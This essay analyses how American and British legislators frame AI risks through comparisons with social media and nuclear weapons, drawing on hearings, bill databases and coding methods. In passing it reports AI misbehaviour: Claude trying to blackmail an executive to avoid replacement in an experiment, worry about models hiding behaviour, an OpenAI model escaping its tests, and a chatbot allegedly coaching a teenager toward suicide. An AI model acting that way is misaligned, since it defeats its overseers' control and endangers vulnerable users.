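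Coding by human judgment is also difficult. For NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, published in June 2026, the journalist Anusha Mathur read members' statements and bills and classified 256 members as critical, positive or mixed. (The party totals in the article add up to 255.) Nearly 70 percent of the Republicans were positive, and nearly 60 percent of the Democrats were critical. Mathur emailed every member to ask whether the label was fair and received complaints from Democratic offices. The first version had a dozen more Democrats in the critical group.

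Representative Dave Min was among those whose label Mathur changed. He had said he feared "a revolution on our hands" if Congress did not prepare for AI's effects, but after the email he sent a milder statement that also praised innovation. Asking people whether a label fits them is a reasonable check, but here it may have made the database a better record of how offices wanted to appear than of what worried the members. The labels also do not separate risks, so a Democrat who feared for jobs and one who feared a loss of control would both be "critical".

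### What Congress enacted

The concerns that dominate hearings differ from those that dominate federal law. AGORA is a database of AI laws and policies run by the Emerging Technology Observatory, a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* (2025) covers 147 documents that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. A document can be a whole law or a single section about AI in a longer one. According to *Introducing AGORA*, the database's developers use both manual and automated steps to screen and label the documents.

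Of the 147 documents, 111 come from National Defense Authorization Acts, the annual laws that set defense policy and authorize defense spending. The other 36 come from 19 other laws. Defense acts make up most of the total partly because members treat them as bills that must pass, and so add provisions that might fail alone. The acts are also broad, with sections on research, education, the Coast Guard and the intelligence agencies. AGORA's counting rule also increases their share, since one defense act can contribute dozens of documents while a short law devoted entirely to AI contributes one.

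Narayanan and Subbu Rathinam (2025) also looked at risks and harms. In AGORA, "risk" means a feature that makes a system more or less dangerous, such as its reliability, and "harm" means a consequence. About twice as many documents addressed risks as harms. The most common risk was security, followed by reliability and safety. More than half of the documents on security dealt with cybersecurity. The most common harms were damage to health or safety, violations of rights or liberties, and damage to infrastructure.

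These labels match the four kinds of risk only loosely. The safety label covers both a review of defenses against AI-enabled biological attacks, which concerns misuse, and provisions to make military vehicles work without GPS. Misinformation appears in a law that funds research on detecting synthetic images and in provisions on deepfakes. Labor is not among the most common harms, although one provision ordered a study of how smart manufacturing would affect factory jobs. Most of the 147 documents order studies, fund research or bring people together, and very few set requirements for AI systems.

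The annual defense act is a simpler explanation for the many military provisions in these laws than the idea that Congress thinks of AI as a weapon, perhaps because of comparisons with nuclear arms. The act would add such provisions to the record even if no member had ever mentioned the atom bomb. The period also ended two months too early to include the Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025 and targets intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones.

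The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA AI governance tracker roundup 4* counts 37 AI sections in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025. One section creates a Pentagon committee to write policy on advanced AI, including systems that approach AGI, and to reduce the risks. It must also assess what adversaries can do with AI. A coder who could give the section only one label would have to choose among loss of control, misuse and military competition.

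A larger project has mapped more than 950 AGORA documents, including many proposals that never became law. According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the rest. Security weaknesses and "governance failure" were among the most covered risks. One of the least covered was the economic and cultural devaluation of human work, which overlaps with labor risk. But the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk subdomain* page warns that the model tended to overstate coverage in documents that used governance language. Nearly every law uses such language, so this error may explain much of the high rank of "governance failure". The researchers also tested the method on only six documents before applying it to hundreds.

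### Coding comparisons and risks together

None of these studies records, for each passage, both the earlier technology a speaker mentioned and the AI risk under discussion. They therefore cannot show whether legislators who compare AI with social media talk more about misinformation than they otherwise would.

The nearest attempt is *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed all 18 published reports from AI committees set up by American state legislatures and governors. It recorded which of 24 standard types of risk each report mentioned and compared the results with 65 research documents that classify AI risks. False or misleading information appeared in 44 percent of the state reports, as did inequality and worse jobs. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm appeared in 16 percent, compared with 57 percent of the research documents. (The study's text also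 gives the 16 percent figure as 13 percent, which does not correspond to any whole number of reports out of 18.) No state report mentioned AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes, a risk that 48 percent of the research documents covered.

These figures show the share of reports that mention a risk, not how much attention the reports give it. A report with one sentence on misinformation counts the same as a report with a chapter on it, and the reports ranged from 5 to 100 pages. One researcher did the matching, consulting others when needed. The research documents are also a demanding standard because they were written to list risks.

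Migineishvili and colleagues noticed that the committees often compared AI with earlier technologies. Illinois likened generative AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, and Massachusetts likened it to the space race. The researchers did not count these comparisons or check whether committees that made them stressed different risks. They could use their data to test whether committees that mentioned electricity or engines wrote more about jobs. Eighteen reports would be too few for a firm answer, but hearings offer far more text.

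A study of hearings could start from CoCoHD, the collection of transcripts that Hiray and colleagues built. It standardizes committee names and lists which members spoke and how often. The code for collecting transcripts is public, so others can add more recent hearings.

Hiray and colleagues also demonstrated a way of coding the transcripts for energy policy. They took more than two million sentences from House Energy and Commerce Committee hearings and kept about 160,000 that contained an energy keyword. Two people independently labeled 1,000 of these by stance on fossil fuels, and a third settled disagreements. Of those 1,000 sentences, 291 were irrelevant despite containing a keyword. The team then trained language models to label the remaining sentences.

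Keyword searches would cause more errors in counting comparisons. A senator who says that deepfakes spread on social media is describing where people see them, not comparing AI with social media. Counting every such remark as a comparison would create a strong link between social media comparisons and misinformation, entirely because of the search method. The word "nuclear" raises a similar problem, because members also discuss nuclear power as a source of electricity for data centers. People would have to read a good sample of the passages before trusting any program to code them.

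Single sentences are also too short to code separately, because a senator may make a comparison in one sentence and describe a harm several sentences later. It is better to code passages, each about one risk, and to mark a passage as "near" a comparison if the comparison occurs in the same exchange between a senator and a witness. Lemke, Trein and Varone have shown that large-scale coding is feasible. They assembled 6,421 statements from German parliamentary debates, government consultations and newspapers to study how politicians, interest groups, experts and officials define AI as a policy problem.

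The coders would need a list of risks and a list of comparisons. The second list could start from the Institute for Law & AI's 55 analogies, with separate entries added for social media and biotechnology, and Stone's typology could help distinguish an arms race from arms control. Whoever codes the risks should not see the comparison, since knowing that a senator had just mentioned Facebook could make an ambiguous harm look like misinformation. Two people should code each passage, and the researcher should report their agreement separately for each risk, because high overall agreement can hide a failure to recognize a rare one. If loss of control appears in 5 of 100 passages, a coder who never recognizes it will still agree with a perfect coder about whether it is present in the other 95.

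The following example uses invented numbers to show how to read the results. Suppose coders find 200 passages about AI risks in hearings of the Judiciary and Armed Services committees. Of these, 80 appear near a comparison with social media, and 48 of those 80 concern misinformation. Of the other 120 passages, 36 concern misinformation. The table gives these totals and splits them by committee.

| Invented data: passages about misinformation | Near a social media comparison | Other passages | Gap |
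|---|---|---|---|
| Both committees | 48 of 80 (60%) | 36 of 120 (30%) | 30 points |
| Judiciary | 45 of 70 (64%) | 18 of 30 (60%) | 4 points |
| Armed Services | 3 of 10 (30%) | 18 of 90 (20%) | 10 points |

In the combined data, misinformation is twice as common in passages near a comparison with social media as in other passages, a gap of 30 percentage points. Most of this gap disappears within each committee. Judiciary often discusses misinformation whether or not anyone mentions social media, and Armed Services seldom does. Judiciary also makes most of the comparisons, accounting for 70 of the 80 passages near one but only 30 of the other 120. The combined figures therefore mostly compare Judiciary with Armed Services, and they overstate how much the comparison might draw attention to misinformation. Since each committee has 100 passages, a simple average of the two within-committee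 gaps is a fair summary. That average is about 7 points, so the difference between the committees accounts for roughly three quarters of the combined gap.

Even the remaining 7 points could be due to chance. If one of the three misinformation passages near a comparison in Armed Services had concerned another risk, that committee's gap would be zero. A researcher would need about 750 passages of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap between 40 and 47 percent, and more in practice, because several passages often come from the same senator. In actual hearings, party, recent events and the choice of witnesses can distort the results in the same way as the committee does here.

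Splitting the data by committee can also remove part of the effect being measured. Under Baumgartner and Jones's theory, comparing AI with social media could have helped bring the issue to Judiciary. If so, part of the difference between the committees is an effect of the comparison, and a count made within each committee would miss it. A researcher could look for this by checking whether members were making the comparison before Judiciary took up AI.

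Coders should also record whether the comparison or the risk came up first, because an existing worry may have prompted the comparison. They should also record whether a senator or a witness introduced each.

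## Hearings that compare AI with social media

Selected passages from a hearing can show how legislators use a comparison, but not how often. The remarks just before and after the comparison can also suggest whether it or the worry came first.

In Senate hearings from 2023 to 2025, legislators used the comparison in two ways. They argued that Congress had acted too late on social media and should act sooner on AI. That argument applies to any AI risk, including job loss and biological weapons. They also treated AI as another online product whose makers profit from holding people's attention, which steered discussion toward false information, addictive design and harm to children.

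### The hearing of 16 May 2023

Blumenthal opened the Judiciary subcommittee's first AI hearing by playing a clone of his own voice. He then said he had wondered what would have happened if it had endorsed Ukraine's surrender or Vladimir Putin's leadership. The first AI harm that senators heard about was a false political message, though nobody had mentioned social media yet.

Blumenthal then listed other harms and called job loss perhaps his biggest nightmare. Almost immediately afterwards, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he said that "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media" and now had to do better on AI. Although he had just raised job loss, he named online predators, toxic content and the exploitation of children as the results of delay, and the bill he mentioned was the Kids Online Safety Act.

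Five other senators connected social media with a range of subjects. (Ossoff described companies that depend on screen time without naming them, and Altman's reply supplied the words "social media".)

| Senator | Point about social media | Subjects the senator connected with it |
|---|---|---|
| Richard Durbin | Government stood back while platforms grew | Early liability standards, then a new agency and international rules |
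| Lindsey Graham | Congress should learn from its mistakes | The right to sue, then licenses |
| Chris Coons | Congress cannot afford to be as late again | How OpenAI decides a model is safe to release, then elections |
| Alex Padilla | Platforms neglected moderation in languages other than English | How well AI models serve speakers of those languages |
| Jon Ossoff | Companies maximized engagement, even among children | The safety of children who use ChatGPT |

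Durbin, Graham and Coons compared AI with social media to make points about timing, and their questions ranged widely. Coons asked the question most relevant to dangerous capabilities, how a company decides that a model is safe enough to release, but the danger he described was a model that provides harmful content. Padilla and Ossoff used the comparison to make points about content, and their questions were narrower. Padilla asked about bias, so a comparison about content does not always lead to questions about misinformation. Ossoff asked about children before he brought up engagement, which suggests that his worry about children led him to the comparison.

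### How "too late" became "the same harms"

In Durbin's exchange with Altman, the argument shifted from timing to content. Durbin had said in his opening remarks that the full committee unanimously approved four bills the week before on the abuse of children through social media, after almost two decades of delay. During questioning, he asked Altman what lessons from Section 230, the liability shield for online services, applied to AI.

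Altman replied that a very new technology needed a new framework, with responsibility divided among the companies that make AI tools, the people who build on them and the people who use them. Durbin returned to the timing of regulation, saying that when online platforms were new, the government's inclination was to get out of the way and give the industry "some breathing space". He then named the harms that had followed: child exploitation, cyberbullying and online drug sales. "I don't want to repeat that mistake again," he said.

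By then "that mistake" could mean either the delay or the harms. It is easy to shift between the two meanings, because anyone who says Congress was late has to say what it was late for, and the available examples all come from social media. Durbin went beyond those examples, asking Marcus which federal agency could respond to AI and how an international body could get the authority to regulate it. But he and Marcus did not discuss whether AI could do kinds of harm that a social media platform cannot.

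Graham began by saying he was trying to find out how AI differs from social media. He then described a mother who complains three times that an app's users are bullying her child, gets no response, and cannot sue after the child's suicide. He chose this social media example even though Marcus had already told the senators about a suicide in which an open-source chatbot seemed to have played a role. When Marcus pointed out that reproducing content is fundamentally different from generating it, Graham agreed in one word and asked whether Marcus would still want companies to be liable.

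Altman objected to the comparison most directly. When Klobuchar asked him about false information on polling places, he said it was tempting to think in terms of social media, but "this is not social media". He called ChatGPT a "single-player experience", in which one person generates text, can check or change it, and must post it elsewhere for it to spread. Klobuchar then moved on to other platforms and Russian interference.

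Altman was right about how text spreads. He also had an interest in distinguishing ChatGPT from social media, since the comparison made his company look like an industry that the senators wanted to punish. He said that ChatGPT lacks an audience but didn't mention that later systems might be able to act.

### Election deepfakes, April 2024

The same subcommittee held a hearing on election deepfakes on 16 April 2024. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2025), begins with Blumenthal's forecast that "a deluge of deception, disinformation, and deepfakes" was about to descend on the public. His main example was a robocall that January in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the state's primary.

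Hawley and Klobuchar both raised social media early, using it to discuss when Congress should act as well as which risks it should address. Hawley asked the Senate not to let "these same companies" that control social media use AI to tighten their hold on politics. Klobuchar said Congress had treated online companies as "little things in a garage" until they became enormous monopolies, and was now struggling to pass bills on fentanyl, child pornography and competition.

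Klobuchar also described a doctored photograph that put "Defund the Police" signs in the hands of people standing near her at a rally. It took about a day to get the platforms to deal with it. She noted that the picture was not made with AI, so her best example concerned how platforms spread fakes, whatever tool produces them.

The hearing moved from elections to deepfake pornography. Hawley read from a *New York Times* article about teenage boys in New Jersey who had used an app to make fake nude pictures of girls in their class. Ben Colman, who runs the detection company Reality Defender, said that 98 percent of deepfakes are pornographic and that 99 percent of the people they target are women. He suggested requiring platforms to scan uploads for AI fakes, as they already do for copyrighted songs and images of child abuse. Hawley replied that Facebook and Instagram were overrun with real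 abuse images despite their rules, and that only the threat of a billion-dollar verdict would change their behavior.

If Colman's figures are roughly right, this digression turned the senators' attention to the more common harm. A newspaper article about AI prompted it, but the proposed remedies, scanning uploads and suing platforms, came from social media. Congress passed none of that day's election bills before the 2024 vote, but it passed the Take It Down Act, on nonconsensual intimate images, the following spring.

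Rijul Gupta, the chief executive of the detection company Deep Media, steered the senators away from loss of control. He told them that people expect AI to be like *The Terminator* but that it is much more likely to produce a society like *1984*. Nobody challenged the remark, although AI could pose both dangers. Gupta, Colman and Zohaib Ahmed, whose company Resemble AI makes cloned voices and tools to detect them, all had products to sell against deepfakes. The fourth witness, New Hampshire's secretary of state, David Scanlan, had no such product and was the least alarmed.

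### Checking the forecast against two elections

Scanlan told the subcommittee that the robocall "did not seem to have an impact". The state's attorney general estimated that between 5,000 and 25,000 calls were made, reporters exposed them within a day or so, and turnout was high in both parties' primaries. Scanlan added that a human impressionist could have made the same recording. Blumenthal objected that nobody could know how many people would have voted without the calls, and Scanlan agreed. High turnout makes a large effect unlikely but does not rule out a small one. The Federal Communications Commission later fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million, and a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in June 2025.

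The feared wider surge in AI election misinformation did not arrive in 2024 either. In December 2024, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported that AI content on elections, politics and social topics had made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections. Meta had a reason to play down the problem, and fact-checkers miss a lot, but no one has shown that a deepfake changed the result of a national election that year.

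Political campaigns spent more than 3,000 times as much promoting AI-generated ads for the November 2026 midterm elections as they did in 2024, according to a count by the journalism institute Poynter reported in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (Nieman Lab, 2026). The 2026 total was $187 million, so the 2024 total was no more than about $62,000. Groups affiliated with the Republican Party paid for about 90 percent of the 2026 ads. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Fortune, 2026) reports that, in a sample of 220 political videos made at least partly with AI, more than 70 percent did not disclose it.

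These figures measure use, not harm. Some of the ads only used AI in place of stock footage, while others were deepfakes, such as an invented monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas. The count also covers only paid promotion, so it would have missed the New Hampshire robocall. Still, the senators seem to have been right in April 2024 that the use of AI in campaigns would grow, though they were wrong about the year.

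That makes it hard to call their attention distorted. When Blumenthal spoke, the American evidence consisted mainly of one failed robocall and a few fake pictures, and the memory of Russian interference on social media in 2016 probably made the threat seem more imminent than it was. But if legislators had waited for the evidence from 2026, they would have had no time to write rules for that election, and most of the sampled videos carried no disclosure.

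### Chatbots and children, September 2025

At the May 2023 hearing, Ossoff warned Altman to get "way ahead" of children's safety, or he, Blumenthal and Hawley would judge the company harshly. On 16 September 2025, Hawley chaired a hearing on that subject before another Judiciary subcommittee, on crime and counterterrorism, with Durbin as the ranking member (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, 2025). Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025) describes the hearing as the first major one by American lawmakers on chatbot safety.

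All three witnesses at the May 2023 hearing had worked for or founded AI companies. None of the five at the September 2025 hearing spoke for one, and three were parents. Matthew Raine, whose son Adam died by suicide that April at 16, said in *Written Testimony* (Raine, 2025) that ChatGPT had spent months coaching Adam towards suicide. O'Brien (2025) reported the parents' testimony for the Associated Press in *ChatGPT went from homework helper to confidant to 'suicide coach'*.

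Megan Garcia's son also died by suicide, after using a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. According to the CADE Project's *Parents tell congress AI chatbots put children at risk*, Garcia told the senators that the company's goal was never safety but "to win a race for profit". The third parent testified as Jane Doe. Her son began to harm himself after using the same service. According to *ICYMI* (2025), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, she said the service was rated suitable from age 12 in the app store and marketed as "fun and safe".

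The two experts came from fields that had long studied children and media. In *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney* (2025), Torney spoke for Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families. Mitch Prinstein represented the American Psychological Association. A committee that saw chatbots mainly as military technology or competition for workers would have had little reason to invite either man.

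After the hearing, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, asked Raine in writing about the signs that ChatGPT was not simply a homework tool but "something designed to foster dependency" (Raine, 2025, *Questions for the Record*). Schiff's question did not mention social media, but the standard complaint about social media is that it is designed to create dependency. A researcher who searched transcripts only for "social media" would miss this kind of comparison.

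Legislators needed the comparison less here than in 2023, because the parents' testimony gave them evidence about chatbots themselves. The families' accounts are allegations that courts have yet to settle, and three parents cannot show how common such harm is. WBHM's *Their teenage sons died by suicide*, an NPR report, says that OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI all responded that they were working to make their chatbots safer. Attention prompted by parents' reports of deaths is a response to evidence, even if the senators were readier to listen because of what they had heard about Instagram.

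Children's use of chatbots had become an election campaign issue by 2026. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale (2026), lists it among the issues that candidates of both parties ran on, along with job losses and utility bills blamed on data centers.

### Where the comparison is accurate

AI and social media are most alike in their business incentives. In May 2023, Hawley imagined AI "supercharging that war for attention" on social media, with systems that know exactly what holds each person's interest. Altman answered that OpenAI did not sell advertising and would prefer people to use ChatGPT less, because the company was short of the chips that run it. He gave the same answer when Ossoff asked about children.

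A shortage of chips is a temporary reason not to seek more users. Later in the hearing, Booker asked Altman whether OpenAI would ever run ads, and Altman said, "I wouldn't say never." The company began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026, so on this point the senators' experience with social media was a better guide than Altman's assurances.

Some of the companies are also the same. Meta and Google built large advertising businesses before they built chatbots, and both families who testified about Character.AI have also sued Google. This overlap does not extend to every developer, since Anthropic has never run a social network.

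Anyone who took the comparison with social media seriously could have foreseen that companion chatbots would be a problem. In *AI is a General Purpose Technology with numerous beneficial uses*, a written statement to a Senate AI forum in late 2023, the computer scientist Andrew Ng asked whether programs that imitate a boyfriend or girlfriend were manipulating people and profiting from the relationship. He noted that YouTube had tuned its recommendations for engagement for years before most of its employees realized that the recommendations were promoting hateful material.

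A social media platform mostly ranks what other people have posted, whereas a chatbot writes its own replies. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono in 2023 that GPT-4 refused requests for content that encourages self-harm. If ChatGPT later behaved as Raine alleges, it did something its developer had tried to prevent. That would be a failure to make a model do what its makers want, though a far less extreme one than a system nobody can stop. Under the social media comparison, it counts as a harm of content or addictive design.

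Remedies for harms to children and for other AI risks may overlap more than the comparison with social media suggests. *Age content restrictions could be coming next for AI chatbots*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports growing common ground between advocates of children's online safety and people who work on AI safety. The witnesses in September 2025 asked for safety testing and possibly age checks. Testing could also catch dangers unrelated to children if someone designs the tests to look for them.

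### Reach, autonomy and danger before release

Ng's statement makes the most explicit argument from social media platforms to AI. Ng argued that risk depends on what an application does and how many people it reaches. A social media company with 100 million users creates far more risk of misinformation than a message board with 100. Similarly, a company whose chatbot has 100 million users is riskier than a research project with 100 test users. Ng therefore wanted more transparency from the largest services, and supported this by quoting Blumenthal's line about failing to meet the moment.

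Blumenthal's remark about timing became part of an argument for regulating content and reach, in a statement that dismissed human extinction as a concern. To show how one might estimate the risk of extinction, Ng multiplied three guesses: a 0.1 percent chance that a leading system goes rogue, a 1 percent chance that other systems fail to stop it, and a 1 percent chance that it gains the means to kill everyone. This gives a risk of one in ten million over a century. Ng called the assumptions debatable. If each guess were ten times higher, the result would be 1,000 times higher, or one in ten thousand.

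Reach is a sensible measure when each user suffers a little harm and the total grows with the audience. It works poorly for misuse, because one user with a dangerous capability may be enough to cause serious harm. For loss of control it can fail altogether, because a model being tested inside a company has no public users. The OpenAI model that escaped from its tests in the Hugging Face incident would have scored close to zero on reach at the time.

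The same gap affects the remedies that senators took from social media. Liability, labels and the removal of posts mostly take effect after a product is in use. At the end of the May 2023 hearing, Hawley proposed a broad right for anyone harmed by AI to sue, and asked how IBM would like to face a $100 billion claim. As Hawley argued, the threat of a lawsuit can make a company more careful in advance, but Marcus answered that litigation can take a decade or more. A lawsuit also requires a victim who can go to court and a defendant who can pay, and there might be neither after a large enough disaster.

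The senators had a chance to discuss systems that act on their own. Marcus brought up Auto-GPT, an open-source program that let a language model use the internet and write code, in his opening statement and again when Hirono asked how to regulate AI. He told her Auto-GPT frightened him and that an outside agency should check such products for cybersecurity risks before release. Hirono, who was short of time, turned to Montgomery and asked how rules based on AI's uses could separate a harmless joke from election fraud when the same tool can produce both.

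## Hearings that compare AI with nuclear technology

Legislators draw opposite conclusions from nuclear history. Some see the bomb as a danger that governments had to contain, and they tend to ask for licenses, inspections and treaties. Others focus on the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, and tend to ask for faster development, more electricity and tighter limits on what China can buy. In two House hearings in 2025, members used the comparison mainly to describe AI development as a race.

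### Licenses and inspectors

At the Senate hearing of 16 May 2023, Hawley asked whether AI would be like the printing press, which he said had spread learning and liberty, or the atom bomb, whose effects he said still haunt the world. Altman preferred the comparison with the printing press, but his proposals resembled nuclear regulation. He recommended a new agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licenses. He also cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a precedent for a global body, though he admitted that the idea might sound naive. The IAEA, founded in 1957, sends inspectors to check that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons.

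Altman thought international standards were feasible partly because training the most powerful models takes advanced chips that few companies can make. Inspectors could monitor those chips as the IAEA monitors uranium and plutonium. Altman's company, OpenAI, stood to gain from licensing because it could meet the requirements more easily than a small competitor.

Hawley's mention of the atomic bomb had little visible effect on his own questions. He asked Altman about the manipulation of voters, and his closing list of present-day harms left out misuse and loss of control, though he may have had in mind worse dangers from later systems.

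### A new Cold War

On 25 June 2025, the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing subtitled "Why U.S. AI Must Lead", so its subject was already a race before anyone mentioned nuclear weapons. The witnesses were Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defense think tank; Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who had helped set up the Pentagon's AI center; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Five of the fourteen members who spoke compared AI with nuclear weapons, an arms race or the Cold War (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025).

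| Member | Comparison | Subjects the member connected with it |
|---|---|---|
| John Moolenaar (chair) | A new Cold War; early controls on nuclear know-how | Keeping chips and know-how from China |
| Seth Moulton | An arms race | Autonomous weapons and an agreement like the Geneva Conventions |
| Ritchie Torres | The Manhattan Project | Electricity for AI, then export controls |
| Ashley Hinson | An arms race | Industry's commitment to the race, then Chinese copying and espionage |
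| Zach Nunn | A new Cold War; the Manhattan Project | Chinese military AI and cyberattacks |

None of these five raised loss of control, but four other members did. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, played a film clip of humans fighting a rogue AI army and promised a bill requiring very capable AI to be "aligned with human values". Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, brought up an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude learned from a fictional company's emails that it was about to be replaced, and in some runs tried to blackmail the executive responsible. Clark told Dunn not to worry, because companies study such behavior and publish the results. Dunn asked whether a system could behave well for six months and then change. Clark said such hidden behavior was very hard to find and would take one of Anthropic's teams a month to test for. "I am not sure I feel a lot better," Dunn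 replied. Nathaniel Moran asked about AI systems that do their own research, and Jill Tokuda asked whether China, Russia or the United States might lose control of an advanced system.

Nobody in this second group compared AI with nuclear weapons, with the possible exception of Moran, who said self-improving AI was a red line that recalled the days when America became a superpower. The split is suggestive, but the numbers are small, and members who spend their five minutes on power plants have no time to raise anything else. Still, experiments on AI and a film, rather than the memory of nuclear weapons, led members to talk about losing control of AI.

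Two witnesses discussed both the race with China and containment. Beall said the United States was in one race with China for commercial and military advantage and in a second race toward superintelligence, which he called "humanity against time". He asked Congress for a classified program to measure the risks of lost control and weaponization. He also said that if uncontrollable systems seemed close, the two countries should discuss safeguards that each could verify. Clark called AI "a proliferation problem as much as one of great power competition", and he included in proliferation both deliberate misuse and systems that do things their creators never intended. *Washington is waking up to AGI*, from the AI policy newsletter Transformer, judged that the hearing was mostly about beating China but also had a substantive focus on safety.

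Beall argued that a laissez-faire approach to nuclear power may have led to an accident, after which regulators overreacted and the country lost access to nuclear energy. He wanted modest federal rules for AI now to avoid the same sequence. His history is only partly right, since private reactors had always needed federal licenses and the industry was in trouble before the accident at Three Mile Island. His advice may still be sound, because Congress often legislates in a hurry after a disaster.

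Mahnken used the "nuclear revolution" to argue for moving forward responsibly despite the dangers. He worried that Americans would overthink the risks, and he suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation. China had signed the declaration from Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, which warned that AI could cause catastrophic harm. The signature does not show how seriously China's government takes that risk, but it makes Mahnken's suspicion doubtful.

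### The race as a reason to pause state laws

Representative Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, opened a House Oversight subcommittee hearing on 17 September 2025 by recalling that America "once competed for dominance in space or nuclear technology". She said the country was now in a race for leadership in AI, and that the winner would shape the standards, ethics and economic benefits. The space race supported her point equally well, so it did not depend on anything specific to nuclear weapons.

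At this hearing, Kinsey Fabrizio, president of the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, used the race to argue for a specific policy. She asked Congress for a ten-year pause on enforcing state AI laws so that American companies could compete with China. The Senate had rejected a similar pause in July by 99 votes to 1. Mace was sympathetic to the request and said that China, Russia and Iran have no guardrails. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, the Democrats' witness, objected that consumer protection would be neglected if beating China became the main goal. She said states were trying to keep "our grandmothers safe from AI".

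The discussion in the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025) covered other risks despite the talk of a race. Mace herself asked what would be most worrying once AI could build its own successors. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, answered that people might lose control of the systems, or that dangerous capabilities might spread faster than institutions could adapt. Members of both parties asked about jobs. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, compared AI with the tractor, which let a few farmers do the work of many.

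Mace brought up nuclear technology a second time to ask why the United States had no small reactors to power its data centers. A search of the transcript for "nuclear" would return more about electricity than about weapons.

### Containment without the bomb

British legislators have argued for containing AI with little reference to nuclear history. On 10 December 2025, members of the House of Commons debated AI safety for about 90 minutes in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where no votes are held. Iqbal Mohamed, an independent, opened by defining the subject as the possibility of AI directly harming or killing people, through weapons, cyberattacks, biological threats or escape from human control. He called for an AI bill and stronger rules on the companies.

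Hansard (2025), the record of parliamentary debates, contains only two remarks that come close to a nuclear comparison. Mohamed read out a 2023 statement by AI researchers and executives that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ben Lake, a Welsh member, described an "apparent arms race" toward superintelligence, but he meant a race between companies. He wanted a worldwide ban on superintelligence until people could understand and control it, and he urged the government to bring the United States and China together to discuss safety.

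Speakers also made other comparisons. Mohamed said that a sandwich faced more regulation than an AI company and contrasted the industry with pharmaceuticals and aviation. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, recalled that Britain had held back from regulating the internet and ended up with a few large companies. Ben Spencer, speaking for the Conservatives, made the case for racing without referring to nuclear history. He said it was naive to expect hostile states to obey international rules on AI, and that Britain must not be left behind.

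Members in the debate discussed job losses, voice-cloning scams, fake sexual images and chatbots that give dangerous advice. Neil Duncan-Jordan, a Labour member, suggested a levy on companies that replace large numbers of workers with AI.

Legislators can therefore pay attention to loss of control without the nuclear comparison. The comparison may still matter in Washington, where circumstances differ. In Britain, PauseAI campaigners had helped Mohamed prepare and had briefed members beforehand, which could explain much of the interest in extinction. Britain is also not a leading contender in the AI race. Mohamed used this to argue for caution, suggesting that if America and China raced to build the strongest systems, Britain could be the country that kept AI under human control.

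### Why the Department of Energy?

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill on 29 September 2025 that looks much like nuclear regulation. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). Anyone who released a system without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day.

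The department would offer classified tests and, within 360 days, send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The plan would have to cover licensing requirements and continuous monitoring of AI hardware. The department would also prepare options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalization. Nationalization would resemble the government's ownership of fissionable material under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

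Despite these similarities, the bill never mentions nuclear technology. The announcement from Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), does not mention it either, and stresses national security, civil liberties and labor protections. Neither document explains why the sponsors chose the Department of Energy, so the reason has to be inferred.

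The nuclear analogy may explain the choice of the Department of Energy. The department is a successor to the Atomic Energy Commission and looks after the country's nuclear weapons, so someone who thinks of AI as a new bomb might well turn to it. Hawley also had his own reasons to remember the bomb, having won federal compensation less than three months earlier for Missourians exposed to radioactive waste from the Manhattan Project. But that experience could equally have made him wary of the government's nuclear establishment.

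The department's expertise explains the choice at least as well. Its laboratories have some of the world's fastest computers and many scientists with security clearances. Their staff also know what information a bomb-maker would need, which matters for testing whether a model would reveal it. Other senators had already wanted to use the department for AI. An earlier bill, AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act*, opened with a finding that the department "has a leading role to play" in making the most of the technology. One of its two sponsors, Joe Manchin, chaired the Senate committee that oversees the department, so he may also have been protecting his committee's jurisdiction.

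Hawley and Blumenthal probably also chose the Department of Energy for convenience. Their 2023 framework for AI legislation had called for a new independent oversight body, which is hard to get through Congress. Their 2025 bill instead places the program in an existing department, ends it after seven years unless Congress renews it, and asks the department to say whether a new office or agency is needed. The sponsors seem to have seen the department as a starting point.

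They could also have picked the Commerce Department, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tested models with companies that volunteered. But the Trump administration had recently removed "safety" from the center's name, and FedScoop presented the bill as a contrast to the president's move away from a safety-centered approach. A program with its own statute would depend less on the sitting president's views.

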